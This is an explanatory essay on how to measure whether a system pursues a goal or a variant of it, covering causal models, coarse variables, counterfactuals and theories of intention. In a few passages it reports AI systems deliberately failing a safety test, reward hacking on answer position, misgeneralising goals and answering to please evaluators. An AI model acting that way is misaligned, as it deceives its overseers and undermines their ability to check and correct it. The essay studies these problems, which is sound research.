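# Measuring Goal-Directedness: How to Tell Whether a System Pursues One Goal or a Variant of It

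## What it means to measure whether a system pursues a goal

A system is goal-directed to the extent that it acts to bring about some outcome. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have long explained the behaviour of people and animals by their goals, and AI safety researchers now want to do the same for software, but quantitatively. Most of their formal measures take the system's behaviour and a precisely stated goal that might explain it (a candidate goal), and score how well the goal accounts for the behaviour. The score therefore depends on how the goal is stated as well as on what the system does.

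The standard example, from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), is a mouse at the centre of a small grid. It sees a block of cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. If it always moves towards the cheese, it seems to be pursuing the cheese, but its exact goal is still unclear. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether any cheese would do or only this piece, whether the mouse's aim is to end its hunger, whether it would still go if it could claim the cheese now but eat it only later, and which part it would run to if the cheese were separated from its proteins. The mouse's moves can't settle these questions, because all of those goals would have led it the same way.

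### Two views of what a goal is

The idea behind most formal measures comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *True Believers* (1981), he describes a prediction strategy he calls the intentional stance. Someone using it treats an object as a rational agent, works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world, and which desires it ought to have, and then predicts that it will further those desires in light of those beliefs. Dennett holds that if this strategy reliably predicts what the object does, then the object has beliefs and desires, and there is nothing more to having them.

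Any object's behaviour can be explained by attributing a goal to it, so what counts is how much the goal improves prediction. A lectern stays where it is, as it would if it wanted to be at the centre of the civilised world and believed it was already there. Dennett replies that this attribution adds no predictive power, because everybody already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the desire to fit. In chess, a player usually has many legal moves, and assuming that the player wants to win narrows them to perhaps half a dozen worth considering. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a score that MacDermott and colleagues built on Dennett's idea, compares predictions from a goal with predictions from pure chance.

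The rival view, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) calls representationalism, is that a system has a goal only if some state inside it represents the outcome and plays the right causal role in producing its behaviour. The paper classes Dennett's view as interpretationism, on which inner states are not directly relevant. It quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, on which an agent desires something if it is inclined towards the actions that would probably produce that thing if the agent's beliefs were correct. Because this definition ties desire to belief, it is hard to infer goals from behaviour. A mouse that walks to the empty side may want the empty side, or it may want the cheese and be wrong about where the cheese is.

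Suppose two candidate goals would lead the mouse to make the same move in every situation it could face. Asking which one the mouse really has makes no sense if a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour, but it may make sense if a goal is an inner state, since that state could represent one and not the other.

Dennett argues that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it then predicts a system's behavior is an objective fact. If two rival attributions predict about equally well, that is an objective fact too. He uses a thermostat to show how added abilities rule out rival attributions. The same control mechanism, with other inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that the thermostat's "desire" concerns warmth in particular. If the device could also detect shivering occupants, use some knowledge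 of geography, and buy its own fuel, fewer of these swaps would leave it working. By that standard, a mouse in a two-way maze hardly narrows down the goal more than the thermostat does, because the maze gives the mouse only two things to do, however complex the animal is.

Very specific desires raise a further difficulty. Dennett doubts that anyone could attribute to a diner the desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette unless she announced it. (Language can also make people state a desire more precisely than they hold it, as when a waiter asks someone who orders baked beans how many they want.) A mouse cannot say what it wants, so on Dennett's view some questions about its desire for cheese may have no answer.

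Behavioural evidence also has practical limits. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that a system which consistently fails at something may lack the ability rather than the goal. They add that a system with the wrong goal may behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when doing so serves that goal. Both are reasons to want evidence from inside the system, whatever one's view of goals.

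### The basic terms

A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the mouse has the cheese. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats belief and desire as attitudes to propositions, and a machine's goal as the counterpart of a desire. Believing that it is hot outside leads to very different behaviour from wanting it to be hot outside. The distinction may matter a good deal in an AI system, which could believe that a war has broken out or have the war as a goal. Philosophers disagree about what propositions are. Some take them to be structured objects with concepts as their parts, while others take a proposition to be the set of possible worlds in which it is true. This disagreement bears directly on when two goals are the same.

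A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the goal favours more. MacDermott and colleagues give their mouse +1 for obtaining the cheese and −1 for missing it. Chalmers notes that there is no obvious absolute scale for how much somebody wants something, so the particular numbers mean little.

A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the system uses to choose an action given what it observes. Examples are "move towards the cheese", "toss a coin" and "move towards the cheese four times in five".

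A causal model is a set of variables with arrows showing which depends directly on which, plus equations or probabilities for how. The mouse needs three:

- S, the position of the cheese (left or right)
- D, the mouse's movement (left or right)
- T, whether the mouse obtains the cheese (yes or no)

An arrow runs from S to D, because the mouse sees the cheese before it moves. Arrows run into T from both S and D, because success depends on where the cheese was and where the mouse went. The probability of any complete course of events is then a product with one factor for each variable:

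P(S, D, T) = P(S) × P(D | S) × P(T | S, D)

The middle factor, the probability of each movement given the position of the cheese, is the mouse's policy.

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes, so the variable's own factor drops out of the product. The mouse moves towards the cheese four times in five, so if an observer sees it go left, the cheese is probably there, and the mouse has a 0.8 chance of obtaining it. If an experimenter instead places the mouse on the left, the chance is 0.5, because the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The difference matters because pursuing a goal means bringing something about, and the 0.8 combines the effect of the movement with what the mouse had seen.

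### One goal or a variant of it

Rajcic and Søgaard describe a goal as a state of the environment in which certain propositions hold, G = {p₁, …, pₙ}. They ask how to distinguish a system directed at G from one directed at {p₁, …, pₙ, pₙ₊₁}, which adds one proposition. Their example is winning a tennis match versus winning it by a certain margin or in less than a certain time. They also ask how to distinguish a system directed at G from one directed at the goal formed by replacing some pᵢ with a pⱼ that pᵢ entails or resembles.

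They do not spell out what resemblance amounts to, though they mention swapping the cheese for cream cheese or buffalo cheese. It helps to split it. Two propositions may be alike because they are true in exactly the same situations, or only because the things they describe tend to turn up together. So a candidate goal has four kinds of variant. For "the mouse obtains the cheese", they might be:

1. A narrower goal: the mouse obtains the cheese before noon. Whatever satisfies this satisfies the original, but not the other way round.
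2. An entailed goal: the mouse obtains some food. The original cannot come true without this one, though a heap of grain would satisfy this one alone.
3. An equivalent goal: the mouse obtains the cheese, whether or not it is raining. The extra words rule nothing in and nothing out.
4. A correlated goal: the mouse reaches something yellow. In this maze the cheese is the only yellow thing.

Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow.

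In the original maze, if the experimenter works in the mornings and leaves no other food about, each of these goals is achieved exactly when T is "yes". If we also assign every goal the same utility for success and the same utility for failure, their utility functions are identical on every outcome that can occur. Any score that depends only on the policy and the utility function must then be the same for all of them, so more trials of the same kind will not distinguish them.

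Other trials might distinguish some of these goals. An afternoon run could test for the narrower goal, and a heap of grain on the side away from the cheese could test for the entailed one. For the correlated goal, the experimenter could offer a choice between a yellow ball and a piece of white cheese. Such trials can't separate the equivalent goals, or settle whether they are one goal or two, because no possible situation satisfies one without the other.

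Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. We need only start from the more modest point that a score for pursuing "the cheese" is also a score for pursuing every variant of that goal that the set-up fails to separate from it.

### Why the difference matters in AI

Rajcic and Søgaard remark that nobody asked such questions about a mouse wanting cheese because, until now, the answers had not mattered. They matter for AI systems because training covers a limited range of situations, and several candidate goals may lead to the same behaviour in all of them. The system is then used in other situations. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system remains competent in the new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

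*Institutional AI* (2026) recounts the best-known case, a set of experiments published by Langosco and colleagues in 2022. Agents learned to run mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. In later tests, they navigated competently to the wrong place and ignored the cheese. The goals "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" had been perfectly correlated until the tests put the cheese elsewhere.

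Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied entailed goals, though they do not use the term. They trained agents to reach one kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross. Reaching a red cross entails both reaching a cross and reaching something red, and in mazes with no other object, all three goals earn the same reward. Brown and Young then placed the agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairings in all, and counted which object each agent reached first. The choices were consistent enough that, when they gave each object a single score for how strongly an agent favoured it, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs they had held back. Shape tended to influence the choice more than colour, so the agents had come to favour one entailed goal over another even though both had earned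 the same reward in training.

Some agents went through a second stage of training with a different object. They still preferred features of the first object, even those that played no part in the second goal. These are toy agents in mazes eight squares wide, but developers also train frontier systems in several stages, some of which are meant to shape values.

Much the same happens in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) studies models trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but the models still came to pursue the answer's position.

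Even careful feedback cannot always remove the ambiguity, as Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove for one important case in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, a system answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining, but its developers have measurements only of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers want the system to report its own best guess, but it could instead pursue the goal of giving whatever answer the evaluators would judge true. Even if the evaluators make no mistakes during training, no strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on the system's behaviour is certain to produce the honest system.

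Friedl and colleagues treat a change of circumstances as an intervention on the causal model, and an agent as a map that gives a policy for every such intervention. A run of trials, with a mouse or a language model, reveals a few entries in that map. Two goals can lead to the same policies in all of those entries and different policies in the rest.

To measure whether a system pursues a goal, an evaluator first chooses variables, writes each candidate goal in terms of them, and decides which rewordings count as the same goal. The evaluator then scores one stated goal and compares its score with those of its variants. If the scores tie, the evaluator can hold an action's effects fixed and see whether the system still takes it, or build situations in which each candidate goal would be best served by a different action. The evaluator can also examine the system's internals. Finally, the evaluator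 judges how strong a conclusion the results support.

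## Choosing variables and writing each candidate goal in terms of them

A causal model can express a goal only if the values of its variables determine whether an outcome fulfils that goal. In the mouse's model, the position of the cheese (S) and the mouse's movement (D) together determine whether the mouse obtains the cheese (T), so a trial has only four possible outcomes. Each yes-or-no goal corresponds to a subset of those outcomes, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible goals, including "obtain the cheese", "go left" and "obtain the cheese on the left". The model cannot express "obtain the cheese before noon" because it has no variable for time.

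If the evaluator adds a variable for the time, with the values morning and afternoon, a trial can go eight ways and the model can express 2⁸ = 256 yes-or-no goals. Another two-valued variable, for the colour of the cheese, raises the number to 65,536. Most of these goals are uninteresting. But if the evaluator leaves out the time, the model can't distinguish "the cheese" from "the cheese before noon", and a reader can't tell from the results that there was a second possible goal.

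The original trials all took place in the morning. Adding a variable for the time lets the evaluator see from the model that the trials left out other times of day, but it doesn't by itself test how the system behaves at those times.

An evaluator may suspect that a system cares about something without knowing what it wants. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. Their method lets the evaluator test a whole class of utility functions at once, but someone still has to choose the variables over which those functions range. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) argues that causal claims are relative to a model, so anyone who relies on a model should justify it. It offers some preliminary principles for choosing variables and concludes that far more work is needed.

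### When one variable covers several things

The evaluator also has to decide how finely each variable should distinguish outcomes. Total cholesterol is the usual example of a variable that is too coarse, because it combines LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, with HDL cholesterol, which helps to prevent it. Suppose a patient has an LDL level of 130 and an HDL level of 70, for a total of 200. A drug that lowers either one by 20 brings the total to 180, but lowering LDL should help the heart and lowering HDL should harm it. "Lower total cholesterol to 180" could therefore refer to either intervention.

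Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, attach invented probabilities to a simpler version, in which each kind of cholesterol is either low or high:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In an imaginary population, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL, which makes the overall chance of heart disease about 0.48. An intervention that sets total cholesterol to medium could cut that chance to 0.1 or raise it to 0.8, depending on the HDL and LDL levels it produces. The chance among people who happen to have a medium total matches neither result. It is about 0.61, because most of them have low HDL and high LDL.

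Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. Someone asked for its effect could honestly give both figures, weight them by a guess about which kind of cholesterol will change, or answer "can't tell". A randomised trial would produce a single, misleading figure, because it would measure only the effect of whichever drug was used. The researchers couldn't tell from the results that another drug might do the opposite.

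The same fault can make a goal undetectable. An evaluator might want to know whether a program that chooses between the two drugs aims at a medium total or a healthy heart. If the model has the drug affect the heart only through the total, it predicts the same effect on the heart for both drugs. The evaluator then can't distinguish a program that always protects the patient from one that always harms the patient.

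A coarse variable may stand in for finer ones if every fine setting with the same coarse value has the same effect on the outcome of interest. In symbols, let f be the function that computes the coarse value from the fine settings, let Y be the outcome, and let do(x) mean an intervention that produces the fine settings x. The condition is:

P(Y | do(x)) = P(Y | do(x′)) whenever f(x) = f(x′)

Spirtes and Scheines give a second set of numbers that meets this condition. The chance of heart disease is 0.1 with low total cholesterol, 0.3 with medium and 0.8 with high, however the total is made up. They call the effect of the total on heart disease determinate. But the total has no determinate effect on another illness in their example, whose chance is 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when it is high. Whether a variable is too coarse therefore depends on the outcome.

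The right variables for the mouse depend on which goals the evaluator is comparing. If the candidates are "obtain the cheese" and "end the hunger", and cheddar and cream cheese are equally filling, one variable for cheese is enough. If "obtain something soft" is also a candidate, the evaluator needs a separate variable for each type of cheese.

Data can sometimes show that a coarse variable is good enough, even when nobody has measured its parts. Suppose a researcher records only total cholesterol, heart disease and the illness linked to HDL. With the first set of numbers, the illness adds information about heart disease even when the total is known, because a patient with a medium total and the illness probably has high HDL, and so a lower risk of heart disease. With the second set, the illness adds no information once the total is known. However, methods for inferring causes from data usually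 assume faithfulness, which means that variables are never independent merely because some of the numbers happen to coincide. The second set breaks this assumption because the two kinds of medium total happen to have equal effects, so Spirtes and Scheines have to relax it. They leave open whether any practical method works in general when manipulations may be ambiguous.

### Putting a total and its parts in one model

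A standard causal model cannot include LDL, HDL and total cholesterol as three variables, because it lets an experimenter intervene on all of its variables at once. As Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) point out in *Causal Models with Constraints*, the experimenter could then set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, although 120 and 70 make 190. The total is LDL and HDL counted together, not an effect of them, so an intervention cannot cut it off from them.

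They solve this by adding to the model a set of permitted combinations of values, here those in which the parts add up to the total. The statement "If X were set to x, then Y would be y" counts as true when Y is y in every permitted combination that also fits the model's remaining equations.

This creates a new problem. If the equations for LDL and HDL still give 130 and 70, no permitted combination has a total of 180, so the experimenter cannot change the total at all. Beckers and colleagues therefore introduce an operation that disconnects a variable from its equation without setting it to anything, leaving the constraint to determine its value. In the patient's case there are three ways to set the total to 180:

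- Disconnect LDL. HDL stays at 70 and LDL falls to 110.
- Disconnect HDL. LDL stays at 130 and HDL falls to 50.
- Disconnect both. Any pair of levels that adds up to 180 is possible, and the intervention is ambiguous again.

(Their worked example includes a third kind of cholesterol, but the method is the same.) With this notation, the experimenter has to specify which part to change.

The same problem arises with variables other than totals. Beckers and colleagues also give a model that describes a point on a plane both by its horizontal and vertical coordinates and by its distance and direction from the origin. Suppose the point is at (3, 4), a distance of 5 from the origin, and the experimenter wants its horizontal coordinate to be 4. Sliding it sideways takes it to (4, 4), moving it directly away from the origin takes it to about (4, 5.3), and rotating it about the origin takes it to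 (4, 3). "Get the horizontal coordinate to 4" is a clear goal, but it doesn't specify what should happen to the other variables, and a system might care about those too.

Constraints also make it possible to use separate variables for two goals when one entails the other. Let F be whether the mouse obtains food. In a standard model with both T and F, an experimenter could give the mouse the cheese but no food. A constraint rules out that combination, so the mouse can only get the cheese, some other food, or nothing. An evaluator who wants to know what the mouse would do if it obtained food must then specify whether the food is the cheese.

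Two candidate goals can be equivalent. For example, a heating system might aim at 20 degrees Celsius or at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A causal model with constraints can include a variable for each scale, but the value of one determines the value of the other, so no intervention can change only one. We therefore can't tell from the causal model whether these are two goals or one goal in two notations.

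### Goals with "or" in them

Suppose the mouse wants cheese or olives. This goal is easy to write as a utility function with a yes-or-no variable for each food. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets cheese, olives or both, and 0 if it gets neither.

The evaluator runs into a problem when asking a causal question such as whether the mouse would stop searching if it had cheese or olives. *Thinking About Causation* (Barbero, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition, in which an intervention assigns one value to each variable in a list of distinct variables. An experimenter can set "cheese" to yes, "olives" to yes, or both to yes, but the definition includes no way to make "cheese or olives" true without specifying which.

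The evaluator could create a new variable for "cheese or olives", but it would have the same defect as total cholesterol, because three different settings (cheese alone, olives alone, and both) would share the value "yes". This doesn't matter if all three would end the mouse's search. But if the two foods together would make the mouse ill and send it looking for water, the new variable is too coarse.

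*Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents* (Rosella and Sprenger, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with an execution. A captain gives the signal, two soldiers fire, and the prisoner dies. Either shot alone would have killed him. Would the prisoner have lived if the left or the right soldier had held fire? He would still have died if only one of them had, but he would have lived if both had.

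Briggs (2012), in *Interventionist counterfactuals*, proposes a rule for such cases based on truthmaker semantics, Kit Fine's theory that a sentence's meaning depends on the states that make it true and are wholly relevant to its truth. Briggs treats interventions in a causal model as these states. The intervention that brings about both A and B makes "A and B" true. "A or B" has three truthmakers: the intervention for A, the intervention for B, and the combined one. A counterfactual (a statement about what would have happened if something had been otherwise) is true when the result it states holds under every intervention that makes its "if" clause true. So it is false that the prisoner would have lived if the soldier on the left or the one on the right had held fire.

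The rule can give different verdicts on counterfactuals whose first halves are logically equivalent:

1. "If the soldier on the left had held fire, the prisoner would still have died." Only one intervention matters here. The soldier on the right still fires, so the sentence is true.
2. "If the soldier on the left had held fire, or both soldiers had, the prisoner would still have died." The rule now adds the intervention on both soldiers, under which the prisoner lives. The sentence is false.

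The two "if" clauses are true in the same situations, because whenever both soldiers hold fire, the one on the left does. The extra words rule out no situations, but they add another intervention to the list. Philosophers call a rule that can treat such clauses differently hyperintensional.

In Briggs's extension, modus ponens, the inference from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B", fails for some counterfactuals whose second half is itself a counterfactual. Rosella and Sprenger keep Briggs's list of interventions but average the probability of the result across them, rather than requiring the result to hold under all of them. They give more weight to interventions that change the original model less. An evaluator who needs an expected effect for "cheese or olives" could use this average, though it depends on how one measures the size of a change.

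Another argument against free substitution doesn't involve causal models. "If the mouse had cheese or olives, it would eat" seems to imply both that it would eat if it had cheese and that it would eat if it had olives. Romoli, Santorio and Wittenberg, in *Alternatives in counterfactuals*, explain why this is a problem if equivalent clauses can be swapped freely. "The mouse got the cheese" is equivalent to "the mouse got the cheese, or got the cheese and met a cat". Substitution therefore turns "if the mouse got the cheese, it would eat" into "if the mouse got the cheese, or got the cheese and met a cat, it would eat". The new sentence seems to imply that the mouse would eat if it got the cheese and met a cat, which doesn't follow from the original. Some theorists conclude that equivalent clauses are not always interchangeable. Others keep substitution and argue that speakers convey the apparent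 implication without strictly saying it.

### The two-switches experiment

In *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals*, Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2018) tested substitution on ordinary speakers. They described a hallway with a switch at each end and a light in the middle. The light is on when both switches are in the same position and off otherwise. Both are now up, so the light is on.

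Each participant, recruited online, judged one of five sentences about this set-up as true, false or indeterminate. Each also judged a control sentence, that the light would be off if both switches were down, which is false. The researchers collected responses from 2,299 native speakers of American English and discarded 38% of them, mostly because the participant had got the control sentence wrong. That left 1,425:

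| "If" clause | The light would be | Responses | True | False | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If switch A was down | off | 256 | 66.0% | 2.3% | 31.6% |
| If switch B was down | off | 235 | 65.1% | 3.0% | 31.9% |
| If switch A or switch B was down | off | 362 | 69.3% | 3.9% | 26.8% |
| If switch A and switch B were not both up | off | 372 | 22.0% | 36.6% | 41.4% |
| If switch A and switch B were not both up | on | 200 | 21.5% | 31.5% | 47.0% |

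"Switch A or switch B is down" and "switch A and switch B are not both up" are true in the same situations. Yet 69% of participants accepted the counterfactual when its if-clause used the "or" wording, and 22% accepted it when the if-clause used the "not both" wording.

When Ciardelli and colleagues showed people both switches down and asked about each clause on its own, 81% judged the "or" clause true and 91% the "not both" clause, so most people did treat them as equivalent. To test whether "not both" was harder to process, they changed the wiring so that the light was on only if both switches were up. Acceptance was then 95% for "or" and 85% for "not both". The large gap had depended on the original wiring, under which putting both switches down leaves the light on.

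Ciardelli and colleagues explain the result by what people hold fixed. People treat "Switch A or switch B was down" as two separate suppositions, and in each one they leave the other switch where it is. With "Not both up", they treat the positions of both switches as open, so they also consider the case where both are down. Ciardelli and colleagues still allow substitution, but only under a stricter standard of equivalence, on which "a fortnight" and "two weeks" count as the same.

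Briggs's rule does not fit these answers. It would make the "or" sentence false, because one of the relevant interventions puts both switches down and leaves the light on. It also gives the "or" and "not both" clauses exactly the same truthmakers, so it cannot explain the gap. The rule may still be a reasonable convention for building a causal model, but it has a serious problem as an account of what people mean by "or". In *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, Lassiter argues that Ciardelli and colleagues' theory also makes several wrong predictions, and traces them to the fact that an "if" clause often does not pick out a single intervention.

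Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Champollion, Ciardelli, and Zhang on de Morgan's law*, replies that the experiment's results can be explained without giving up substitution in counterfactuals. "Or" may tend to suggest "but not both", or the wording may affect which situations people regard as close to the actual one. "A or B" draws attention to the switches as independent things, so moving both seems a larger departure than moving one, whereas "not both up" draws attention to their joint position, so moving both seems no more remote. On this view, the two sentences have the same truth value under any one standard of closeness, but each leads people to adopt a different standard. Schwarz observes that it sounds odd to affirm the "or" sentence and deny the "not both" sentence in the same breath, as one would expect if a single standard had to apply to both.

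Schwarz also thinks the gap is somewhat smaller than it looks. About 21% of participants accepted that the light would be *on* if the switches were not both up, and they may have read "not both up" as "both down". Excluding a similar share of the participants who judged the "off" version raises its acceptance from 22% to about 28%, still far below 69%.

Schwarz's proposal about closeness is stronger than the suggestion that "or" means "but not both", since at most 19% of people read the clause that way on its own. Ciardelli and colleagues thought a shift of context unlikely because both sentences mention the same two switches, but Schwarz's distinction between independent and joint positions could explain why one occurs. Romoli and colleagues reproduced the main effects with a simpler scenario and linked them to the word "not", after finding a difference between sentences with and without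 it even when neither contained "and" or "or". They conclude that substitution fails, but that people may still be considering the smallest change that makes the "if" clause true.

An evaluator does not need to resolve this dispute, because on all of these accounts, people who hear equivalent descriptions of a change may consider different changes. Two evaluators who state the same goal in different words could therefore disagree about what would happen if the system achieved it, without noticing that they have different interventions in mind. They can avoid this by listing the interventions.

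### Listing the variables and goals in advance

Dennett's lectern, whose "desire" to stay put was chosen to fit what it was already doing, shows why the evaluator should settle the variables and the rival goals before seeing any data. One way of doing it is this:

1. Write down the suspected goal in plain words, then at least one narrower goal, one entailed goal and one correlated goal. Ask someone who doesn't share the suspicion to add others.
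2. For each pair, describe an outcome that would satisfy one goal and not the other. Whatever distinguishes that outcome (the time, the colour, the kind of food) needs a variable. If no such outcome is possible, record the two as alternative wordings.
3. Check each variable for hidden parts. Split it if two ways of producing the same value would have different effects on anything that another goal mentions.
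4. Where one variable is a total of others or follows from them by definition, write the link as a constraint rather than an arrow. For each planned intervention on such a variable, say which parts will change.
5. Give every goal a number for each possible outcome. If a goal contains "or", include the outcome in which both halves are true.
6. Mark the outcomes that the planned trials can produce.

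For the mouse, part of the result might look like this, with 1 for success and 0 for failure:

| What the mouse obtains | Cheese | Cheese before noon | Food | Something yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow cheese, morning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow cheese, afternoon | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| White cheese, morning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Brown grain, morning | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Yellow ball, morning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
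| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original maze can produce only the top and bottom rows, where all four columns agree. The other rows can guide changes to the maze. "The cheese, whether or not it is raining" has no separate column because it would duplicate the "Cheese" column.

No list of candidate goals is complete, and somebody will probably think of another after seeing how the mouse behaves. The new goal can go into the table with a note of when it was added, but it needs to be tested on new trials, because the person who proposed it has seen the old ones and may have shaped it to fit them.

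## Deciding which rewordings count as the same goal

Almost everyone would agree that a heating system that aims at 20 degrees Celsius also aims at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. It is less obvious that a mouse after the cheese is also after "the cheese, whether or not it is raining", and even less obvious that it is after food. Each example infers one goal from another, and logicians call a rule that permits such inferences a closure principle. They have argued about closure mostly for intentions, which are goals that an agent has decided to act on, but much of the argument applies to goals in general.

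### Four closure principles

Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, set out four principles on which one intention would bring another with it:

1. Logical entailment: if p logically entails q, anyone who intends p also intends q.
2. Necessary entailment: if p cannot be true without q, anyone who intends p also intends q.
3. Logical equivalence: if p and q logically entail each other, anyone who intends one intends the other.
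4. Necessary equivalence: if neither p nor q can be true without the other, anyone who intends one intends the other.

They also let "necessarily" mean "as the agent knows", so the principles about necessity cover consequences that the agent has learned from experience. Equivalence is entailment in both directions, and whatever follows logically also follows necessarily. Closure under necessary entailment is therefore the strongest of the four principles and closure under logical equivalence is the weakest, so anyone who rejects the weakest has to reject them all.

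Intention isn't closed under known entailment. The usual example, which goes back to *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990), is a dental patient who intends to get a filling and knows that it will hurt, but doesn't intend the pain. *Pro-attitudes* (1994) makes the same point about goals. Philosophers call this the side-effect problem.

A filling doesn't logically entail pain, so we need a different counterexample to closure under logical entailment. *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention* (Beddor and Goldstein, 2023) gives one in which the police intend to arrest whoever committed the murder. They can't do that unless there was a murder, but they don't intend that there was one.

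Standard logical tools handle cases like these badly. Konolige and Pollack (1993), in *A Representationalist Theory of Intention*, observe that every recent formal account except their own had used a normal modal logic. In such a logic, an agent intends whatever is true in all the possible worlds where she gets everything she intends. If the patient thinks all of these worlds are possible, each contains the pain along with the filling, so the logic implies that she intends both. Applied to belief, the same kind of logic implies that people believe every consequence of their beliefs, which is at least a fair description of a perfect reasoner. Khaitovich and Özgün see no such justification in the case of intention, since the patient won't intend the pain however well she reasons.

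Cohen and Levesque's own solution treats an intention as a kind of persistent goal. Creel (2005) explains in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* that an agent keeps a persistent goal until she believes that she has achieved it or that she never can. The patient will look for another dentist if the first one cancels, but she won't look for some other way to get hurt if the dentist offers an effective anaesthetic.

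Intending one thing must still sometimes require intending another, though. Someone who intends to ski at Zermatt and Chamonix but doesn't intend to ski at Chamonix seems confused. The same goes for necessary means. In Beddor and Goldstein's example, Carol intends to get drunk, believes that she must buy alcohol first, and foresees a hangover. She'd be irrational not to intend to buy the alcohol, but she needn't intend the hangover.

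### Intentions as answers to a question

Beddor and Goldstein explain the difference by treating an intention as an answer to the question of what to do. They represent this question, the agent's decision problem, as a partition, which divides the relevant possible worlds into cells that do not overlap. Each cell is one of the courses of action that the agent is considering. Carol's problem has four: buy and drink, buy and not drink, drink without buying, and neither. A proposition bears on the problem if it is true in exactly the worlds of one cell, or of several cells taken together. The agent intends p if two conditions hold:

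- p is true in every world in which she gets what she intends.
- p bears on her decision problem.

Carol can intend to buy alcohol because "Carol buys alcohol" covers two whole cells. "Carol gets a hangover" covers only parts of cells, because some people drink without getting a hangover and some wake up ill without drinking. She expects the hangover in every world where she gets her way, but it doesn't correspond to any choice she is making.

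The theory also limits what may go into a decision problem. An agent can deliberate only about what she believes might be under her control, so the police are not deciding whether there was a murder. If she is considering an end, she should also consider any means she believes necessary to it. Beddor and Goldstein don't require her to consider side effects, because attention is limited. Carol is more likely to get her drink if she thinks about whether to buy alcohol, but not if she thinks about whether to have a hangover.

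But suppose Carol does think about the hangover and decides to drink anyway. "Drink and have a hangover" now looks like one of the options she considered, so the theory seems to imply that she intends the hangover. Rozeboom raises a general version of this puzzle in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, asking whether a rational agent can foresee an effect she considers important without intending it. Beddor and Goldstein suggest building the decision problem only from actions that Carol believes will help to cause what she wants, all things considered. These include buying and drinking but not the hangover. This gives the right answer, but the answer now depends mostly on Carol's beliefs about what causes what. Anyone applying the theory to a machine would need to know the machine's causal beliefs before drawing the partition.

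A second repair matters more for rewordings. Suppose Ana's problem has only two cells, "ski at both resorts" and "don't ski at both". Then she could intend to ski at both without intending to ski at Chamonix, because "Ana skis at Chamonix" is true in some possibilities in the second cell and false in others. Beddor and Goldstein prevent this by considering what a sentence is about. A simple sentence is about a single yes-or-no question, and a compound sentence is about all the questions its parts raise. Ana can therefore intend to ski at both resorts only if every cell of her problem settles, for each resort, whether she skis there, and in that case she also intends to ski at each one.

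The repair also treats some equivalent goals as different. "The mouse gets the cheese, whether or not it is raining" raises questions about both the cheese and the rain. A mouse choosing only between cheese and no cheese has no answer to the question about rain, so it counts as intending to get the cheese but not as intending the longer version. Without the repair, it would count as intending both.

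### Equivalent goals that seem to come apart

Khaitovich and Özgün think the theory is still too coarse. If two simple sentences are true in the same worlds, they raise the same question, so an agent must intend both or neither. They give three cases in which an agent knows that two propositions stand or fall together and seems to intend only one:

- **The teeth.** A patient with a severe dental disease will certainly lose his teeth without treatment. Treatment lowers the chance to 50%. By agreeing to it, he intends to save his teeth with a 50% chance, but he doesn't intend to lose them with a 50% chance.
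- **The taxpayer.** A citizen pays her taxes to stay out of trouble with the law. By the custom of her country, the monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies. She pays her taxes if and only if the monarch spends her taxes on ceremonies, since he can't spend what she hasn't paid. She intends to pay, but she doesn't intend the spending.
- **The ticket clerk.** A station has two platforms, and a train leaves each of them every hour. The code (2;13) belongs to the train that leaves platform 2 at 13:00. A customer who knows only the code asks for a ticket for that train. The clerk, who knows the system well, looks for the right ticket in a pile of 48. He intends the customer to have a ticket for (2;13), but he gives no thought to the platform or the time.

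The clerk is a problem for the partition theory because his decision problem has one cell for each ticket. "The customer gets a ticket for a 13:00 train" covers two of these cells, and "the customer gets a ticket for platform 2" covers 24. Both propositions are relevant to his decision problem, so the theory implies that he intends both.

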